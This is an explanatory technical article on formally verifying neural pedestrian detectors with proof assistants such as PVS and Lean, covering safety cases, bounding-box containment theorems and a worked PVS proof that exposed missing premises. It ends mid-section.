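# Formal verification of neural perception components in interactive theorem provers

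## Learned detectors, proof assistants and safety arguments

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and conventional software, but applying it to neural perception components is newer and harder. These components are neural networks that identify what is nearby from camera images or other sensor readings, and they are trained on examples instead of programmed with explicit rules. Some of the research uses interactive theorem provers, programs in which a person writes definitions and theorems and the machine checks every step of the proof. A typical result is that a car will not hit a pedestrian if the network behaves in a specified way, so the value of the result depends largely on that condition.

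### From camera to brakes

A detector is a learned function that maps an image or other sensor reading to a report of what is there. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe how a self-driving car processes a camera frame. Software first evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and shrinks the frame, which in high definition holds more than six million numbers (1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values each). The detector then draws bounding boxes and assigns each one a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". A bounding box is an upright rectangle, defined by four coordinates, that should enclose one object. The boxes go into a database that combines them with readings from other sensors, tracks each object and estimates where it is heading. A motion planner uses the database to choose what the car does next,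 and control electronics operate the brakes, accelerator and steering.

In a camera-only system, the planner's only information about a pedestrian is a rectangular bounding box. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, consider a planner with no safety margin, which treats everything outside the box as free road. If the box cuts off part of the pedestrian, the car may drive into the space that part occupies.

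*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler example of the same chain. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Radar tracks the objects ahead, and software computes the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the detector examines the camera image where the radar found the object. If the detector reports a pedestrian, and a separate check does not flag the image as unlike the training data, the car brakes at full power. The system can fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking", an emergency stop for a traffic cone or an animal. Borg and colleagues rate the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, although the driver can still brake in that case. A detector that reports pedestrians on weak evidence is also unsafe, because the driver can do almost nothing about an unnecessary emergency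 stop.

To train a detector, engineers collect images and pay annotators to draw a box, called a label, around each object. Labels can differ from the ground truth, which is where the objects actually are, because an annotator may leave a foot outside the box or overlook someone in shadow. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network's boxes are close to the labels.

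The usual measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

Training images are only a sample of what the car will meet. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which the system should work. SMIRK's ODD is a restricted set of situations on rural roads. Formal work models the ODD as a set of images or situations, so any given image is either in the ODD or outside it. Nobody can list every member of that set because, as Paterson and colleagues point out, a vision system on open roads has too many possible inputs to collect them all.

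### Arguing that a system is safe

When a detector overlooks a pedestrian, it is often working as its developers built it but is not good enough. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses these hazards, while the older ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions.

Borg and colleagues note that SOTIF leaves each company to decide what evidence to collect and how to argue that it is sufficient. Companies usually present that argument in an assurance case, called a safety case when the concern is safety. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. These cases grow large. The one for SMIRK's detector draws on 34 separate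 documents, data sets and test results, even though SMIRK has a single function and a narrow ODD.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, represents such an argument as a diagram. It has six main types of element, shown here with invented examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector finds every pedestrian within 80 m |
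| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for day and night |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results on the verification images |
| Context | Rounded box | The scope of a claim | Rural roads, dry weather |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support | The radar reports every object on the road |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a choice | 80 m exceeds the braking distance |

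An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed because they would let a claim support itself. Placing two goals beneath a third is a claim that the third holds if both of them do.

The lower claims in a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) argument may not imply the upper one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. The boxes hold ordinary sentences, so a human reviewer has to judge whether the inference holds, and can easily supply a missing premise without noticing. Cheng and colleagues applied a stricter, logical test by translating a GSN argument about a pedestrian detector into the proof assistant PVS.

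### What a proof assistant checks

An interactive theorem prover is also called a proof assistant. Every expression written in it has a type, such as image, number or statement. If someone applies a function for images to a speed, the software rejects the expression before any proof begins. A definition names an expression. An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof, and a theorem is a statement with a proof.

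Three lines written in Lean, one such system, show how these fit together. They assume a type `Image` and two properties of images. `InODD` means that the image is in the operational design domain, and `Found` means that the detector has found the pedestrian in it.

```
def Missed (d : Image) : Prop := ¬ Found d
axiom finds : ∀ d : Image, InODD d → Found d
theorem no_miss : ∀ d : Image, InODD d → ¬ Missed d := fun d h m => m (finds d h)
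```

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for every", → means "implies", and `Prop` is the type of statements. The first line defines a miss as a failure to find the pedestrian. The second is an axiom, which assumes that the detector finds the pedestrian in every image from the ODD. The third concludes that there are no misses in the ODD, and the text after its `:=` is the proof. The proof takes any image `d`, a proof `h` that `d` lies in the ODD, and the supposition `m` that the detector missed the pedestrian in `d`. The axiom, applied to `d` and `h`, gives `Found d`. But `m` means "not `Found d`", which contradicts this, so the supposition is false.

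The proof no longer checks if someone removes the axiom or strengthens the theorem to cover images outside the ODD, but it still checks if the axiom is false. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so a detector could meet them and still make this axiom false.

People usually write proofs as high-level commands, which the software expands into elementary steps. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) distinguishes the script a person writes from the low-level proof object that results. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can recheck that object. In many proof assistants, a small core called the kernel makes the final check of every step, so a bug elsewhere in the software may block a correct proof but should not let a wrong one through. Some trust is still required, and *The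 kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* (Naskrecki) describes the aim as concentrating it in code and rules small enough to inspect.

Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so that one can check another. The method works even for proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

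PVS, the prover used in the pedestrian example, has by contrast no small kernel, according to *Response to Lasse Rempe-Gillen* (Wiedijk, 2014), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Anyone who relies on a PVS proof therefore has to trust more code. This is a minor concern for an argument of a few lines that a person can also follow on paper.

Six proof assistants matter for work on neural networks:

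- PVS, from the research institute SRI International, pairs a typed higher-order logic (one that can make statements about all functions or all properties) with automatic procedures for routine steps, and NASA's Langley centre uses it in several verification projects.
- Isabelle/HOL also uses higher-order logic, and most proof-assistant models of machines that couple software to physics are written in it, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues observe in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026).
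- The Rocq Prover, formerly Coq, can turn verified definitions into runnable programs as well as check proofs.
- Agda is a functional programming language whose types can depend on values, so that a type can fix the exact dimensions of an image.
- Lean is likewise both a programming language and a proof assistant, with a large community library of mathematics called Mathlib.
- Imandra is an industrial system in which every definition is an executable program, and financial firms such as Goldman Sachs and Citi use it.

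### Neural solvers

A proof assistant needs a person to find the proof, or at least to steer towards it. A neural solver runs by itself on a much narrower question. Its user supplies a trained network f, a condition P on the numbers going in and a condition Q on the numbers coming out. The task, in the formulation of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, is to decide whether

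∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The solver tries to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to prove that none exists. Marabou, αβ-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and ERAN work this way. Their oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a network that gives advice on avoiding mid-air collisions based on five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

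Solvers compute bounds from the network's weights. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, propagates intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass it on unchanged, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it doesn't track that both neurons hold the same value. Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Further splits narrow it more but require increasing computation. Many solvers combine this splitting, known as branch and bound, with linear constraints that preserve some of the relations between neurons. Others use looser bounds to handle larger networks, so they may fail to prove a true property.

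A solver needs conditions stated in terms of the network's numerical inputs. For ACAS Xu, these inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write the condition directly. For a camera, they are pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixel values that identifies images of a person 80 metres away. The embedding gap is the difference between a property stated in physical terms and the same property stated over the network's inputs.

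Users of proof assistants can model roads, speeds and braking and prove claims about unlimited stretches of time, but they cannot feasibly work through a large network's arithmetic by hand. Daggitt and colleagues therefore use a proof assistant for the system and a neural solver for the network. The system property Φ is the safety statement about the whole system, for example that the car stays on the road. The network property ψ is a statement about the network alone, on which the rest of the proof relies. The proof assistant represents the network as an opaque function, with only its input and output types and the properties that the user assumes of it. A person proves that every function with property ψ yields a system with property Φ, and the solver shows that the actual network has property ψ. Some solvers can also produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program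 can check, so the user does not have to trust the solver's own code.

### No code to follow

Proofs about ordinary programs rely on the program text. Lean's website shows one for binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The theorem states that if the search finds nothing, the number is not in the range searched. The proof follows the structure of the function, with a case for each branch, and a programmer wrote each branch for a reason.

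A trained network consists of weights and a scheme for combining them. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026), which defines networks inside Isabelle/HOL, includes an example with only three parameters, two weights of about −4.73 and −4.61 and a constant of about 2.27. If both inputs are 0, the weighted sum is 2.27. If either is 1, the sum is negative. A reader can therefore see that, for inputs of 0 and 1, the sum is positive only when both are 0. Nobody can read a detector with millions of weights in this way, and no group of its weights is labelled as representing a leg or a winter coat. Daggitt and colleagues write that such a network has no semantically meaningful decomposition, so a proof cannot proceed piece by piece as it would for a program.

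Brucker and Stell write that tools for certifying high-assurance systems depend on human-readable code that people can analyse and test, which a trained network does not have. It usually lacks a detailed specification too, because developers use example images instead. Anyone who wants a proof about a detector has to write the requirement first, then find other support for whatever they cannot prove from the weights.

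## What counts as a safe detection

A proof can use a property such as "the detector found the pedestrian" without defining it, but the theorem then doesn't specify where the bounding box has to be. Someone must decide which boxes are good enough. Developers already score detectors by intersection over union (IoU) and usually count a detection as correct when its IoU passes a threshold such as 0.5. Using that threshold in a safety proof is a problem because a box with a higher IoU can be more dangerous than one with a lower IoU.

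### Overlap and containment

Suppose the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. One detector's box is as tall as the label but only 36 pixels wide, so it misses a four-pixel strip of the label. Its IoU is 3,600/4,000, or 0.9. Another detector's box is 60 pixels wide and 120 tall and encloses the whole label, so its IoU is 4,000/7,200, or about 0.56. With a planner that keeps no safety margin, the car may drive into the strip that the narrow box misses. If the car stays out of the wide box, it cannot hit a pedestrian inside it. Cheng and colleagues drew the same contrast and concluded that, with such a planner, IoU has no direct correlation with safety.

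Cheng and colleagues instead define a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the pedestrian's labelled box. Containment protects pedestrians only if the planner never lets the car enter a predicted box. If the planner also keeps a margin around each box, containment is stricter than it needs to be. They kept the wording informal and encouraged readers to add conditions for partly hidden pedestrians and for size, which reflects distance.

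A box that fills the whole image satisfies containment, because it contains every label. A car with that detector would brake constantly, so a usable specification also has to limit the boxes. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) combines a weaker form of containment with a preference for fewer boxes and less total area. An object counts as safely detected when one box of the right class covers at least a set fraction of it, 60% in the experiment. Up to 40% of a pedestrian's labeled box could then lie outside the detected box, so this version suits only a planner that leaves a margin around detected objects.

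### How far to enlarge a box

Detectors rarely produce boxes that fully contain the label, so Cheng and colleagues enlarge every predicted box by factors measured on training images (1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their example). In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) asked which factor would be enough in the worst case if all they knew about the detector was a minimum IoU.

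To enlarge a box by a factor k, they keep its centre fixed and multiply its width and height by k. Their theorem concerns upright boxes and any α above 0 and up to 1:

If the IoU of the predicted box and the label is at least α, enlarging the predicted box by a factor of k = (2 − α)/α guarantees that it covers the label, and no smaller factor guarantees this.

P is the predicted box, L is the label, and I is their overlap. The proof starts with I because the overlap always lies inside L, while P can be in many positions.

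1. The union of P and L is at least as large as L. If the IoU is at least α, the area of I is therefore at least α times the area of L.
2. Divide the width of L by the width of I, and the height of L by the height of I. The product of these two ratios is the area of L divided by the area of I, which is at most 1/α. Neither ratio is below 1, because I lies inside L, so neither can exceed 1/α.
3. Let x be the width of I. L is then at most x/α wide. The worst position for I is flush against one side of L, because the whole shortfall, at most x/α − x, then lies on the other side. To cover it, I has to increase its half-width from x/2 to x/2 + x(1/α − 1). The ratio of these is 1 + 2(1/α − 1), which equals (2 − α)/α. The same reasoning applies to the height.
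4. P contains I, and it still does after both boxes grow by the same factor. Their centres stay where they are, while the difference between their half-widths gets larger. The enlarged P therefore contains the enlarged I, which covers L.

No smaller factor is enough when P has the same height and left edge as L but α times its width, which makes the IoU exactly α. For a label 40 pixels wide and α = 0.5, P is 20 pixels wide. Its centre is 10 pixels from the label's left edge and 30 from the right, so its half-width has to grow from 10 to 30 pixels to cover the label, a factor of 3.

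For a minimum IoU of 0.7 the factor is 1.86, and for 0.9 it is 1.22. Low thresholds produce much larger boxes because the factor applies to both width and height. In the example, P grows from 20 by 100 pixels to 60 by 300, which is 4.5 times the area of the label, even though its height already matched the label's. Engineers can also choose the enlargement factor k first, in which case every detection needs an IoU of at least 2/(1 + k), or 0.8 when k is 1.5.

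Schuster and colleagues proved the theorem on paper rather than in a proof assistant, although three of the four had used PVS for the 2021 argument. The proof should be easy to mechanise, since four numbers define an upright box and four inequalities express containment.

The paper contrasts the theorem's formula for k with factors measured on data, which are safe only if the detector behaves on the road as it did on the training images. The formula itself does not need that assumption, but its premise does, because someone still has to show that the IoU stays above α in operation. A missed pedestrian has an IoU of 0, and there is no box to enlarge.

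### The planner's buffer and the measured factors

Many planners already keep a fixed distance from obstacles, and the enlargement can be smaller if the planner does part of the work. A buffer of X metres on each side of a box W metres wide adds 2X/W to the width factor. The enlargement that remains necessary is

max(k − 2X/W_max, 1),

where W_max is the greatest width at which the object can appear. The widest case matters because a fixed buffer is a smaller share of a wider object.

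For cars, Schuster and colleagues use the largest size that German traffic law allows, 2.5 metres by 7. Such a car is 7.43 metres wide across its diagonal, and a 50-centimetre buffer lowers the width factor only from 3 to 2.87. With a minimum IoU of 0.9, a buffer of about 82 centimetres makes enlargement unnecessary. The buffer helps more with pedestrians because they are narrower. If no pedestrian appeared wider than one metre, 50 centimetres would reduce the width factor from 3 to 2. The calculation assumes flat ground. It also assumes that the detector classifies the object correctly, because W_max differs between cars and pedestrians.

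To find out how pessimistic the worst case is, the same researchers ran the YOLOv5s detector on training images from the CARLA driving simulator and measured the width factor that cars actually needed.

| Minimum IoU | Factor from the theorem | Largest measured | Mean measured | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
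| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes needed almost no enlargement, so a factor of 3 is far more than they required, but at a minimum IoU of 0.5 the largest measured factor is about ten standard deviations above the mean. Even a designer who set the factor six standard deviations above the mean would have left part of at least one car uncovered in the images used for the measurement.

### Distance

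Containment in the image does not guarantee that the reported distance is correct. An object 2 metres wide and 20 metres away looks exactly as wide as one 2.5 metres wide and 25 metres away, so a detector that reports three-dimensional boxes can enclose a truck perfectly in the camera view and still place it five metres too far ahead.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition to rule this out. The predicted box must still enclose the object in the camera view, but its side facing the car must also be no farther away than the object's. The paper's score, USC (for "uncompromising spatial constraints"), multiplies a measure of coverage by a measure of distance. Coverage is the share of the true box that lies inside the predicted one. *USC* (2022) adopted this measure because IoU reflects coverage poorly. The narrow and wide boxes described earlier,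 with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.56, have coverage of 0.9 and 1.

Liao and colleagues report how closely several scores correlate with collision rates in simulated driving. The correlation is 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual benchmark score. It is 0.806 for the nuScenes detection score, another standard benchmark, and only slightly higher, at 0.814, for USC alone. Averaging the nuScenes score and USC gives a score whose correlation is 0.925. USC covers only boxes that match a real object, so it leaves out missed objects and false alarms, which also cause collisions.

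### Which images show a pedestrian

These definitions all assume that each image has a correct box, so they do not close the embedding gap. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) observe that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, let alone one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs. Anyone who could write such a definition could program a detector from it without machine learning.

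This is a problem for industry as well as for logicians. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, recommends deriving safety requirements partly from definitions of the input space, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). A company can define that space in words such as "rural roads, dry weather", but a proof about the network requires a definition in terms of pixel values.

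#### Simulators

CAMUS avoids the missing definition by making a simulator part of the requirement. The simulator g takes a list of settings s, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather, and returns an image g(s). The settings record where the pedestrians are, so the requirement can refer to them directly. For a perception network p, it has the form

∀s: Φ(s, p(g(s))).

Φ can be any property that relates the simulator's settings s to the network's output. For example, it can require that the network p recover the settings from the simulated image g(s) to within a tolerance ε, written ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε. The specification in effect defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one.

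The result therefore applies to real pedestrians only as far as the simulator resembles the world. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that the images have to be realistic and varied enough, but they offer no formal test for either. The requirement also has to exclude pedestrians who are completely hidden, for example by a truck, because many positions then produce the same image and no network can recover the right one. Excluding these cases requires a definition of "visible".

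In 2019, the CAMUS tool translated only the network into logical form, but a solver also needs the simulator in that form. The experiment used small black-and-white images in which each white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to raise an alert if one appeared in the bottom half. Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that an obstacle can be formally defined in this setting even without a simulator. They left the results for a later version of the paper.

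Newer work replaces the simulator with a small neural network that a solver can handle. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train such a network to generate the camera image for a given distance to an obstacle. Its other inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a reader can tell which conditions a proof covers. This was impossible with earlier image generators, which drew their variation from random numbers with no physical meaning.

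Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, and divided its possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, almost all because the analysis had not reached them yet. Most of the failures probably have little to do with perception, because full braking in the model is about 7.9 m/s² and the car could not stop in time from just under a third of the starting states even with perfect perception. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels and come from a simulator, and the researchers state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

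*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses realistic scenes called "Gaussian splats", which software can reconstruct from photographs as three-dimensional clouds of coloured blobs. The method computes a lower and an upper bound on the colour of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions, and it can handle scenes with 750,000 blobs. This makes the rendering itself part of the proof, but the proof covers only pedestrians that someone has put in the scene.

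#### Other networks as the definition

Xie and colleagues use a second network as the definition. They train a "specification network" g to recognise stop signs and then require of the driving network f that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A solver can check this because both networks are just arithmetic. In tests on traffic signs, the solver proved a similar property for every trained network, namely that whenever the specification network recognised a class of sign, the network under test output that class. The images were 16 by 16 pixels and the networks had a few dozen neurons. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the success. On handwritten digits, the solver found counterexamples in every case it finished.

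The weakness is that the specification network g can be wrong. If both networks fail to detect the same faded sign, the property holds for that image and the car drives on. If g never output "yes", the property would be true of any driving network. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture, which makes shared mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

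Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take their definitions from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They built a specification language whose terms are human concepts, and a map between CLIP's internal representation and that of the network they want to check. An engineer can then write requirements in familiar words, but their meaning depends on CLIP and on the map's accuracy. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also builds specifications from learned representations and acknowledges the same difficulty: two situations can be close in the representation and still differ in the way that matters to the requirement.

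#### Contracts on the output

Another option is not to describe images at all. A perception contract, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply to cruise control, specifies how wrong the output may be in each true state of the world. If a pedestrian is 40 metres away, for example, the contract might allow any reported distance between 36 and 42 metres. Write M(x) for the set of outputs that the contract allows in state x, and R for a set of safe states. The contract has to meet two conditions:

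- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment the contract covers, the perception system's actual output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from any state in R, the car stays in R if its controller receives any output in M(x).

Correctness involves only the controller and the physics, so it can be proved. All the difficulty of defining a pedestrian is part of conformance. Researchers have no formula for the images, so they check conformance against recorded data. Experts also have to name the environmental factors that matter, such as fog or rain.

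Conformance can fail in practice. Miao and colleagues used contracts learned from data to correct perception errors in 45 simulated scenarios that had ended unsafely. This made 33 safe, and they suspect that the other 12 involved outputs outside the contract. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also uses recorded data, but it replaces the set of allowed outputs with a probability for each output, given the true state and the environment.

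### From crashes to missed frames

A car company usually starts with a limit on crashes, not a limit on errors in each state. ISO/PAS 8800 does not connect the two. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for deriving these targets, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

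The template's top claim is a bound on the probability that, at a randomly chosen moment, the car is in a crash caused by a perception error. Analysts split this bound among hazards. For each hazard, they multiply three bounds: how often the dangerous situation occurs, how likely the detector is to make a damaging sequence of errors in it, and how likely that sequence is to end in a crash. They also need evidence that no other sequence of perception errors could cause the crash, and they set aside part of the total bound for unlisted hazards. They then split the detector's errors by conditions such as rain or crowding until they reach error rates for single frames, which engineers can test.

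Salay and colleagues analyzed one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a detector that uses lidar (laser ranging) at ten frames a second. At 40 km/h, a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a crash in the worst case. The software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 or so during the approach. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. After allowing for sampling error, they used 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is then about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

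With a stopped car every 500 metres, this gives a probability bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second. At 40 km/h, that would permit a crash about every 5,000 kilometres, although the assumptions behind the bound are deliberately pessimistic.

Assuming that misses are independent can understate the risk. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case where every miss came from a car the detector never recognises, the chance of a dangerous sequence would be close to the miss rate, several hundred times higher than the calculated figure.

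ISCaP also does not fully define a miss. It represents the correct output for each frame as a function from sensor readings to boxes, without defining that function. A frame counts as a miss when no predicted box matches the true one "well enough", and whoever applies the template has to choose the standard. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box that left half of the stopped car uncovered could count as a detection. Salay and colleagues assume that once the detector has found a car, the system gets everything else about it right, so this error would not appear in the crash estimate.

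## A pedestrian detector's safety argument translated into logic

In their PVS study, Cheng and colleagues address bounding boxes that leave part of a detected pedestrian uncovered. They wrote an argument in Goal Structuring Notation that enlarging the boxes is enough to correct this error, then tried to prove in PVS that its conclusion follows from its premises. The proof failed until they added two premises that were missing from the diagram.

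### The post-processor

The leading detector in 2021 reached a mean average precision of only 78.5% on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cheng and colleagues therefore left the network unchanged and modified its output. Most detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and a routine step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score. Cheng and colleagues added a second step, the post-processor, which enlarges every remaining box.

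To set the factors, engineers run the trained detector on the training images. Wherever a box does not fully cover the pedestrian's label, they measure the smallest factors by which the box's width and height would have to grow to cover it. The paper works through an example with three boxes.

| Predicted box | Width factor needed | Height factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left of the image | 1.9 | 1.0 |
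| Centre | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Remaining box | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The post-processor stores the largest value in each column, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, and applies both to every box the detector produces on the road. This enlarges each box to 2.28 times its original area, even if it already covered the pedestrian, as the remaining box in the table did. Cheng and colleagues describe taking the maximum as the simplest option and advise allowing for variation in the data when setting the factors.

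### From sentences to formulas

The argument for the post-processor has one goal, G1, and two supporting claims, E1 and E2. Roughly, the enlarged boxes are big enough on the training images, and the training images are like the road, so the enlarged boxes are big enough on the road. A reviewer could easily accept this argument.

Cheng and colleagues translated the three sentences into logic by hand. PVS works only with the resulting formulas, and no software checked whether they mean the same as the sentences.

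| Claim | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The training data faithfully approximate the operational design domain (ODD) | ∀Behavior, F₁, F₂: (∀d: Training(d) → Behavior(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))) → (∀d: ODD(d) → Behavior(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))) |
| E2 | On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian's label | ∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), label(d)) |
| G1 | In the ODD, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian | ∀d: ODD(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d)) |

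The symbols have these meanings:

- d is an image. Training(d) means that it belongs to the training data, and ODD(d) that it belongs to the ODD.
- DNN(d) is the detector's output for the image, before enlargement. The letters stand for "deep neural network".
- label(d) is what the annotator drew, and ground_truth(d) is where the pedestrian really is. Both are boxes.
- Enlarge is the post-processor, with its factors of 1.9 and 1.2.
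- Cover(A, B) means that A covers B.
- Behavior stands for any relation between two boxes. Covering is one such relation, and overlapping is another.
- F₁ is any operation on the detector's output, such as enlarging it. F₂ is any way of assigning a box to an image, such as taking its label.

E2 and G1 follow their English sentences closely, but E1 required choosing a meaning for "faithful approximation", which has no single definition. Cheng and colleagues mention one candidate from learning theory, a bound on how much worse the detector may perform on new images. To keep the example simple, they instead required that any relation that holds on every training image also hold on every image in the ODD, a condition they call extremely strong. Because E1 covers every such relation and function, it needs PVS's higher-order logic.

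### Two missing premises

G1 does not follow from E1 and E2. Suppose the ODD contains a single image, which is also the only training image. E1 is true because the ODD contains nothing outside the training data. The pedestrian in the image occupies pixel columns 100 to 140, but the annotator overlooked a trailing foot and drew the label from 100 to 130. The enlarged box runs from 95 to 135 and is tall enough to cover the label, so E2 is also true. But the box leaves out the last five columns of the pedestrian, so G1 is false.

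The English version already had this gap. E2 concerns the "ground-truth label of the pedestrian", a phrase that doesn't distinguish the box an annotator drew from the place where the person stood, while G1 concerns the actual pedestrian. In the formulas, Cheng and colleagues used two functions, label and ground_truth, which made the gap visible. If they had used one symbol for both, G1 would have followed immediately from E1 and E2, PVS would have accepted the proof, and the assumption about the annotators would have stayed hidden.

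The premise that closes this gap is E3: on the training data, the label always contains the pedestrian.

∀d: Training(d) → Cover(label(d), ground_truth(d))

This claim concerns the annotators' work, and a single label that is too small makes it false. A company can investigate it because it covers a finite set of stored images that people can inspect again.

Even with E3, PVS could not complete the deduction. It needed E4, which states that covering is transitive (∧ means "and"):

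∀A, B, C: (Cover(A, B) ∧ Cover(B, C)) → Cover(A, C)

Any reader who knows what "cover" means will assume that if one box covers a second and the second covers a third, then the first covers the third. In the PVS file, however, "cover" is only a name for some relation between boxes, and not every relation is transitive. For example, a box spanning columns 0 to 10 overlaps one spanning 8 to 20, which overlaps one spanning 18 to 30, but the first and third boxes do not overlap.

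E4 is a fact of geometry and did not have to be an assumption. If the file had defined covering by comparing the edges of the two boxes, PVS could have proved E4. If A's left edge is no further right than B's, and B's is no further right than C's, then A's is no further right than C's. The same argument works for the other three edges. E3 would remain an assumption under any definition of covering, because it depends on what the annotators did, which geometry cannot establish.

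### The proof

Cheng and colleagues split the proof in two. They first proved a lemma, E5, which states that the enlarged boxes cover the real pedestrians in the training data:

∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d))

The PVS proof of E5 takes eight commands.

1. Three `lemma` commands make E2, E3 and E4 available as assumptions.
2. A `skolem` command introduces an arbitrary image, d1. Whatever the proof establishes for d1 holds for every image, because it uses no special feature of d1.
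3. Two `inst` commands apply E3 and E2 to d1. If d1 is a training image, its label covers the pedestrian and its enlarged box covers the label.
4. A third `inst` command applies E4 to the enlarged box, the label and the ground truth, in that order. If the enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian.
5. The command `grind`, which runs PVS's automatic procedures, combines these statements and finishes the proof.

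G1 then follows from E1 and E5. E1 holds for every choice of Behavior, F₁ and F₂, so it holds when Behavior is Cover, F₁ is Enlarge and F₂ is ground_truth. In that case, the part of E1 about training images is E5, and the part about the ODD is G1. The proof takes three commands in PVS. Two bring in E1 and E5, and the third, `grind`, finds the right substitutions automatically.

Because Cheng and colleagues establish E5 first, they need accurate labels (E3) only in the training data. Applying E1 directly to E2 would show that the enlarged boxes cover the labels throughout the ODD. To conclude that the boxes also cover the pedestrians, the proof would then need accurate labels throughout the ODD, but nobody labels the images that a moving car records.

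### What PVS was told about the network

The PVS file contains one declaration for the network:

`dnn: [IMG -> BB]`

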